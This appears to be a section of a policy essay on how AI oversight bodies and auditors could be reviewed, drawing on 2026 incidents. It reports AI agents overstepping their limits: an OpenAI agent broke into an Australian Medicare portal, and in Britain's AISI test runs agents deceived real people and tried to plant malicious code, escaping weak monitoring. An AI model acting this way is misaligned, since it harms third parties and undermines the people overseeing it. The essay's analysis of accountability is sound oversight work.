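### State laws, and an audit that found 17 problems instead of one

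American states have gone further than the federal government in making enforceable AI rules. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which the governor approved that September, requires the largest AI developers to publish and follow a safety framework that sets out how they handle serious risks. They must report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the attorney general can sue those that break the law. From 2027 the office must publish a yearly summary of the incidents, which will provide information about the companies and depend on what they choose to report.

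New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, creates an office to oversee AI developers within the state's Department of Financial Services, which regulates banking and insurance. The office must publish yearly reports, which it writes itself.

Both states have auditors who could examine these offices. New York's comptroller has already audited a body that enforces an AI rule, though a much smaller one. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use automated tools to choose between job applicants to have those tools checked for bias every year and publish a summary. The city's consumer and worker protection department enforces this rule, largely by responding to complaints.

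The department had surveyed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. In December 2025, the comptroller's auditors reported that they had found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. They also called the city's helpline with test complaints about hiring tools, and three quarters of the calls did not reach the right department.

The 17 cases were only potential breaches, and the audit can't show whether applicants suffered discrimination. But its method is good because the auditors repeated the regulator's own work on the same companies, so they didn't have to estimate what would have happened under better enforcement. The helpline test is just as useful, because a department that waits for complaints will think there are no problems if the complaints go somewhere else, as the FCA did for a long time with London Capital & Finance.

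### Who checks California's private auditors

Governor Gavin Newsom signed two further bills on 9 September 2026. They set the first American standards for outside audits of AI, according to MLex's *California enacts AI bills setting new standards for third-party audits* (2026). Under both bills, private firms conduct the audits and a state body, the Government Operations Agency, oversees the firms.

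The first law covers "independent verification organizations", auditors that the agency recognises as expert in assessing AI risks. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) gives the final text. By January 2028 the agency must publish criteria for choosing these auditors and procedures for suspending or removing them. Grounds to consider include conflicts of interest, misleading reports and lapses in cybersecurity. The company being assessed may pay its verifier at market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. Financial auditors work on similar terms, and a client can still replace them after a harsh report.

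No developer has to use a verifier. The earliest versions of the bill would have protected certified developers against lawsuits over harm caused by their AI, first with a full defence and later with a presumption that they had taken reasonable care. Under the final law, an audit is only relevant evidence. This limits the damage a bad verifier can do, but it also gives developers less reason to hire one.

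Each verifier must report every year to the agency and the legislature, summarising its methods and disclosing changes to its governance, funding and the information in its application. It does not have to say how many systems it assessed, how many had serious faults, or whether any it found satisfactory later caused harm. An earlier draft would also have made verifiers report on whether existing tests and safeguards were adequate, but that requirement was removed.

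*SB 813*, an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, describes a draft of the bill with a standing commission on AI standards and safety. The final law instead gives the work to an existing agency. The agency must consult widely, convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, and report the groups' findings to the legislature. It must also review its criteria regularly, but no clause provides for a review of the agency itself.

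The second law (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026) covers anyone who audits the internal controls that an AI system needs to comply with California law. From January 2029, these auditors must register with the agency. They may not check their own work, or assign anyone to an audit who worked in an important role on its subject at the audited company in the previous 12 months. Nobody may seek or accept a job with the company while auditing it. An earlier version also banned such jobs for a year after the audit, but the final law does not.

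The agency learns about bad audits mainly from complaints. Anyone can report misconduct on its website, and the agency may then investigate, remove the auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general. If it finds that a licensed accountant has broken the law, it passes the case to the state's accountancy board, which must investigate and report back. The law does not require the agency to inspect a sample of audits each year.

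Complaints are a weak way to find lenient auditors. The auditor gives its report to the audited company, which has no reason to complain that the report was too kind, and people harmed by the system may not know an audit took place. The auditor's own employees are the most likely source of complaints, and the law protects them from retaliation. Auditors must also keep their evidence for at least ten years, so a later reviewer could reconstruct what they knew. The agency can write further regulations and might use them to introduce routine inspections, which would be closer to the PSA's sampling of the nursing regulator's files.

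### Self-policing under the White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's new name for AI). The accord is one page long and voluntary, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), and the president described the approach as "self-policing". Concern had grown after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic hacked into other companies' systems.

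Each company promises four layers of control. As set out in Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*, they are:

- internal controls that monitor what a model can do and stop it from hacking into systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them again
- an independent committee of the company's board that receives the reports and makes sure someone fixes the problems

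The third layer sounds most like an outside review, but it examines the company rather than the regulator. The accord does not establish a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Six companies could therefore hire six auditors who use six methods, and nobody could compare the results. California's register probably won't help much, since it covers audits of compliance with state law and the accord is not a state law. The companies did agree to meet regularly to develop standards, and the accord allows for its measures to become law later.

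Five days after the signing, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with three other officials, and it reports to the president and his chief of staff, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. Its stated task is to ensure that America "continues to lead the World" in AI. That mandate puts it in a poor position to tell the public that an American company is breaking its safety promises. Japan's nuclear regulator had a similar conflict when it belonged to a ministry that promoted nuclear power.

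One of the other leaders, Andrew Ferguson, also chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which can sue companies for deceiving consumers. A company that publicly promised an independent audit and never held one might be open to such a lawsuit. But the commission would first have to learn of the broken promise, and Ferguson would then have to decide whether suing a leading AI company was compatible with his other job. The force is due to report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days, or by around the start of February 2027.

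## Whether after-the-fact review could work for AI oversight

California's new law on AI verifiers, which lets a state agency recognise private auditors and remove them, resembles an older academic proposal. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) suggests that governments license private regulators and require AI companies to buy their services. Gillian Hadfield works at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark works at Anthropic, an AI company that would have to buy these services. They first circulated the idea in 2019, and a law journal published the current version in 2026.

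Under their plan, the government sets the required results and each private regulator chooses its own methods. Companies can pick a regulator and switch later, so the regulators compete on cost and efficiency. They should not be able to compete by being lenient, because the government audits each one against those results and can suspend or revoke its licence.

For self-driving cars, the required result could be a low accident rate. Suppose two private regulators oversee fleets that drive the same distance, and the fleets have 200 and 260 accidents. Chance alone would produce a gap that large only about one time in 200, so the government would have good grounds to question the second regulator. The government would still need to check whether careless carmakers had chosen that regulator because it was cheap.

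Hadfield and Clark's most detailed example is much harder to measure. To reduce the risk that someone uses an AI model to make a biological weapon, licensed firms would attack each model to find its weaknesses, a practice called red teaming. The government could not rank these firms by counting biological attacks, since it hopes there will be none. Instead, a group of experts would decide whether a firm's testing "warrants high confidence" that a model is not vulnerable, and would keep revising what that means. This is a judgement about the quality of a test, though Hadfield and Clark call it an outcome measure. Their plan therefore relies least on measured results where the possible harm is greatest.

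The plan also creates a licensing agency, which someone should review. Hadfield and Clark say the threat of losing a licence has to be realistic, so a reviewer could check whether the agency had ever revoked one. The reviewer could also re-examine a sample of the firms the agency had approved.

The *Incident Report* from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes how AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, misbehaved during the institute's tests in July 2026. AISI said it intended to have METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, independently review the incident, and that the two were still working out the scope.

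### Evidence a reviewer could use

The reviews of banks, nurses and aircraft suggest several kinds of evidence that would also be available for an AI oversight body. Applying them to AI is an untested inference. Most of the examples come from two incidents in 2026: AISI's test runs, and an OpenAI agent's break-in at a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system.

Incident reports are the easiest to collect. The AI Incident Database, a public list of reported harms, has an entry on the Medicare break-in. It also lists a A$439,000 consultancy report for the Australian government that reportedly cited works that don't exist, so a simple count would treat the two as equal. A more serious weakness is that an incident can't be reported until someone notices it. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, OpenAI's chief strategy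 officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the Medicare break-in might not have been discovered if his company had not disclosed it. A company that searched less than OpenAI would also have reported fewer incidents. By October OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents, and was spending over US$500,000 a day searching its records for more.

A reviewer could also check an AI body's risk forecasts against what happened later. AISI had judged that letting agents use the open internet during some tests was an acceptable risk, and it admits that "we did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as models improved. A reviewer can't easily score a judgement that a risk is "acceptable", because the judgement doesn't include a probability or date. Suppose an institute lists 20 events and gives each a 10% chance of happening within a year. If the forecasts are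 right, two events should happen on average, and five or more should happen only about 4% of the time. A reviewer who counted five could reasonably suspect that the institute was too optimistic. However, the 4% figure holds only if the events are independent, but one unexpectedly capable model could cause several at once.

A reviewer could retest a model that the body has already assessed instead of waiting for later events. New York's auditors did something similar when they rechecked the 32 companies that the city had surveyed. With AI models, one retest is not enough. In AISI's July tests, Anthropic's Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs. If each run independently carried the same risk, a reviewer who repeated the test ten times would still have about a 10% chance of seeing nothing wrong. The reviewer would also need the developer's help. AISI could switch off the models'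 filters against misuse because the developers treated it as a trusted partner. The company may also no longer offer the version that AISI tested.

Decision files are better evidence of what officials knew. In November 2026 Australia's government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the Medicare break-in after a senator requested them. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) used them to reconstruct who learned of the break-in and when. But the messages are about the response to OpenAI's warning, so they are unlikely to show why nobody in the government noticed the break-in in June.

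The last kind of evidence is whether the body has enough skilled staff and access to do its job. A reviewer can check this before the body has done much work, by counting its engineers and asking which models it may test, for how long and with which safeguards removed. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* (2026) reports calls for more money and staff for Australia's AI Safety Institute and its new Office of AI. Good staffing and access don't guarantee good work, though. AISI had access to models with their filters off, which was much better than an ordinary customer's access, but it was also one of the conditions that made the July incident possible.

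### The British test runs of July 2026

AISI tests how well models can hack by giving them a task, such as finding a protected piece of data, inside a simulated network called a "cyber range". In July it compared an old range with a new one, using seven models in 122 runs. Its staff had deliberately given the models access to the open internet, partly to let them download tools.

Between 25 and 28 July, agents in 10 of the runs took 19 actions aimed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to press a volunteer to accept it. The volunteer refused. AISI's security staff noticed unusual internet traffic on 28 July and stopped all the runs within about an hour. AISI found no evidence that the actions caused harm, but said that in several cases the agents came close to succeeding.

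Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two. According to Scientific American, AISI called the Mythos sequence the clearest case it had seen of an agent using sustained, possibly deceptive behaviour against a real person without being told to.

AISI names several causes. The task was hard, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that it could not succeed within the test. Nobody had told the agents to stay off the wider internet or not to deceive people. AISI had general monitoring but no system for monitoring the tests as they ran. According to Pinsent Masons, AISI published a 35-page technical report, which is more than many regulators disclose about their own mistakes.

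An outside reviewer could start from this account and test it:

| What a reviewer would ask | Records needed | What the reviewer could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Who accepted the risk of open internet access, and when did anyone last reconsider it? | Dated risk assessments, approvals and minutes | Whether the decision was reasonable at first, and how long it stayed in force after models had changed |
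| Why did the cyber ranges lack network controls that AISI used in all its other evaluations? | Design documents and security advice | Whether this was a considered exception or an oversight |
| What did the staff know about similar incidents before 25 July? | Messages, warnings and briefing notes | Whether a relevant warning reached the people running the tests |
| Why did the behaviour go unnoticed for up to three days? | Traffic logs, alert settings and staff rotas | Whether AISI would have caught an agent that used ordinary internet traffic |
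| Had it happened before? | Transcripts of earlier tests | Whether July was the first time, or the first time anyone noticed |

The third question matters because a similar incident was already public. OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test earlier in July. The Australian Signals Directorate, which is responsible for the government's cyber security, first published a notice about it on 24 July (ASD, 2026), the day before AISI's agents began to misbehave. One day may be enough time to consider pausing a test, though it is very little time to redesign one. Reviewers could check AISI's messages from that week to see whether anyone raised the possibility of a pause.

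AISI says in its defence that open internet access and disabled filters were common practice in testing advanced models. A reviewer should take this seriously, because it suggests other competent people would have made the same choices. But the whole field may have shared a mistaken assumption, as Davies thought financial regulators had before 2008. AISI's use of network controls in other evaluations is better evidence, because it shows its own staff knew of a safer method.

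The reviewer could not conclude much about how often agents behave this way. Mythos 5 did so in 21% of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 3%, but the runs were not independent, because some agents found and used accounts that earlier agents had left behind. The reviewer also could not say whether AISI's testing makes the public safer overall, since nobody can observe what developers would have done without it.

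METR has the technical skill for the review, but the arrangement has some of the weaknesses of the 2007 nuclear mission to Japan. AISI invited METR and is helping to set the scope. METR also does evaluations for AI developers, and Hadfield and Clark note that its founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI, whose model was among those that misbehaved. Parliament or the National Audit Office could reduce AISI's influence over the review by writing the questions and leaving METR to answer the technical ones.

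### The Medicare break-in and the government's readiness

A standing reviewer can investigate without waiting for an accident. In Australia, it could check every few years how quickly a warning about an AI agent would reach someone able to act on it. The Medicare case suggests what such a check might have found.

OpenAI had asked an agent to research public spending on medicines. The agent failed to get non-public data from one government institute, then broke into the Medicare statistics portal early on 19 June, Australian time. It accessed aggregate statistics and internal files, but OpenAI found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* describes the portal as a legacy system.

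News of the break-in took 92 days to reach the prime minister's office. Apparently nobody knew about it for the first 54. OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, but waited another 29 days before emailing Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. The news then took nine days to get from that agency to the prime minister's office, the National Office of Cyber Security and the AI Safety Institute.

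The 29 days concern OpenAI's conduct, so a reviewer of public bodies should ask only whether the law should have required the company to report sooner. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed the 29 days to "validating and investigating the facts". The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that Kwon apologised at a hearing in October and said the company had learned to notify people even with partial information.

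The government is responsible for the nine days. OpenAI's email arrived at 2.42 am on Thursday 10 September, at an address for tip-offs from the public. Services Australia staff found it at 2.12 pm on Friday, in what the agency calls a "daily sweep". A daily check should find an email within 24 hours, but staff took more than 35 to find this one. They began validating the report on Monday and confirmed the weakness on Tuesday.

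Some facts mitigate the delay. OpenAI presented its email as a report of a "security vulnerability", and an agency that receives many of these has to check them before alarming ministers. Faster handling could not have undone the June break-in, though it might have fixed the vulnerability a few days sooner. The reviewer would also need to know what the rules required. If no procedure required Services Australia to inform the AI Safety Institute, the delay in doing so was a fault in the procedures. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, an aggregated news story, says the government's own review called for clearer rules on reporting and escalating such incidents.

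The 54 days deserve more attention than they have received. Kwon said the break-in was "not super-sophisticated", yet Services Australia did not notice it. A reviewer has to be careful with hindsight. The Australian Signals Directorate's notice about Hugging Face can't count as a warning that the agency ignored in June, because it came out five weeks after the break-in, but an earlier federal advisory can. iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI* reported the advisory's warning that advanced AI was cutting the time between the discovery of a weakness and its exploitation from days to hours. Australians for AI Safety's *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025) reported a survey in which 80% of experts thought government measures against unauthorised actions by AI agents were inadequate, but the survey came from a campaign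 group and named no particular system.

A standing reviewer could measure readiness directly. It could send realistic warnings to the tip-off addresses of 20 agencies and time how long each takes to reach the right person. It could also hire security testers to try, with permission, to get into a few old portals and see whether the agencies notice. New York's auditors learned a lot from a similar test of a telephone helpline.

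Existing reviewers have examined related subjects. The Australian National Audit Office's *Managing the Privacy of Client Information in Services Australia* (2025) appeared six months before the break-in, but an audit of clients' privacy would be unlikely to cover a portal that holds only statistics. The National Office of Cyber Security's *MediSecure Cyber Security Incident Evaluation Report* (2025) is a precedent for evaluating a cyber incident afterwards and publishing the result. However, that office was one of the bodies that learned of the Medicare break-in late, so it would be reviewing itself.

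The government instead ordered a rapid review by its own agencies, which were to consider, among other things, whether existing processes suited incidents involving AI. On 10 November it accepted all the review's recommendations. It had not released the full report by then, according to HeadTopics, so outsiders could not check how critically the agencies had assessed themselves.

The review may also have found that no public body was responsible for preventing such a break-in. GovTech Review's *Government report explores risks and controls for AI agents* (2026) reported that the AI Safety Institute had released its first publication, a commissioned study of the risks from AI agents, only in August. The institute had no power over OpenAI. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that the government now plans an AI safety regulator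 that can evaluate models and enforce significant penalties, and intends to introduce the legislation in 2027. Parliament could use the same law to require a review of the regulator, set its date, name the reviewer and give the reviewer a right to see the regulator's files.

### Models that change faster than reviews

A reviewer who reported in mid-2021 and again in mid-2026 would have written the first report before ChatGPT was released and the second when AI agents were breaking into government websites. Findings about how an oversight body tested one model may be useless by the time they appear.

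The best way to keep reviews from going out of date is to examine how the body makes and updates decisions, since that changes more slowly than the models do. AISI's failure to revisit an old judgement about internet access would be worth knowing about whichever model it was testing. A body could also make each such judgement lapse when a more capable model arrives, and a reviewer could check a sample every year. Urgent reviews can also be quick. Australia's took less than seven weeks from the announcement of the break-in to the acceptance of the recommendations.

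This deals with slow reviewers, but regulators may still be slow to act on reviews. The FAA took more than three years to finish a rule that two reviews had encouraged. A similar delay in AI could last through several generations of models.

### Secret files

Reviewers would need to read some material that is commercially valuable or would be dangerous if it leaked, such as a method for getting past a model's safeguards. The usual answer is to give a few security-cleared reviewers full access and publish their report without the sensitive details. The reviewers could still tell the public how many decisions they examined, how many they disagreed with and what kind of material they left out.

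That works for files the public body already holds. It works less well for a body such as AISI, which tests models by agreement, because a company might share less with AISI if it fears that reviewers will later see the material. Only a legal duty to provide access would solve this. The public would also have to trust the cleared reviewers' summary, which is easier if someone other than the government of the day appoints them.

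### Experts with ties to the laboratories

The people who best understand advanced models have often worked for the companies that make them. Hadfield and Clark mention Barnes and also Paul Christiano, who worked at OpenAI before he became head of AI safety at the American institute. Hadfield and Clark consider such moves useful because engineers take their knowledge with them. The obvious risk is that people who come from the companies may favor them, as in the home-crowd bias that Levine describes.

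Much of a review doesn't need such experts. Gloster was a judge, and any competent auditor can ask why a daily sweep took 35 hours. For the technical parts, a reviewer can hire former company staff as advisers, publish their past employers and shareholdings, and keep them off questions about those employers. Two experts with ties to rival companies may also notice each other's biases, except the ones they share.

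A few questions remain where nearly every qualified reviewer has a stake. For instance, AISI cannot yet say when its agent understood that it was dealing with real people. Only specialists can judge whether AISI has analysed this well, and most of them will have worked for a developer, an institute, or an organisation that depends on a developer or institute for access. Disclosing these ties helps readers discount the specialists' views but does not provide an independent view.

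### Vague mandates

A law may give a body several aims without ranking them, as the EU's AI Act does. Australia's plans in November were vague in another way, because the government's statement did not define a model that acts out of control or explain how evaluations would work, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026). A reviewer can't judge whether a regulator dealt properly with out-of-control models until someone defines them.

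Very precise standards can be easy to check but miss serious risks. Hadfield and Clark describe a Chinese standard that requires developers to keep at least 500 test questions that a model should refuse to answer and 500 that it should not refuse. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second. A reviewer could repeat that test in an afternoon, but a model could pass it and still break into a website, because the test covers only what the model says.

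A better reply is to have the body set its own tests in advance by publishing each year which risks it will examine and which results would make it raise an alarm. Outside experts can tell the reviewer whether the plan was sensible. This is enough if the body's aims are unclear, but if they conflict, as safety and rapid adoption sometimes do, only the legislature can rank them.

### Harms that people dispute

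Australia's prime minister called the Medicare break-in unacceptable, and his deputy, Richard Marles, called its impact "relatively minor". Marles also said the break-in raised questions about whether OpenAI had broken the law, but police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. Pinsent Masons notes that some commentators wondered whether the companies' earlier incidents were stunts to show off their products.

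Legislators can avoid some of these arguments by deciding in advance which events count. They could require a review whenever an agent enters an outside system without permission, whether or not it takes anything valuable. Aviation investigators already work this way. Under that rule, the Medicare break-in would lead to a review, but AISI's July tests might not, since its agents mostly tried to deceive people rather than enter their systems, so the list of events would need to include serious attempts.

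No such list can settle the dispute between people who think advanced AI could kill very large numbers of people and those who think this is close to impossible. As with other rare disasters, several years without one would barely favour either view, and near misses help only if people agree on what nearly happened. A sceptic could read AISI's report as describing a badly configured test, while a worried reader could see an early version of something much worse. A reviewer doesn't have the evidence to settle this, but can check whether the body stated its own estimate of the risk, said what would change it, and prepared as carefully as that estimate required.
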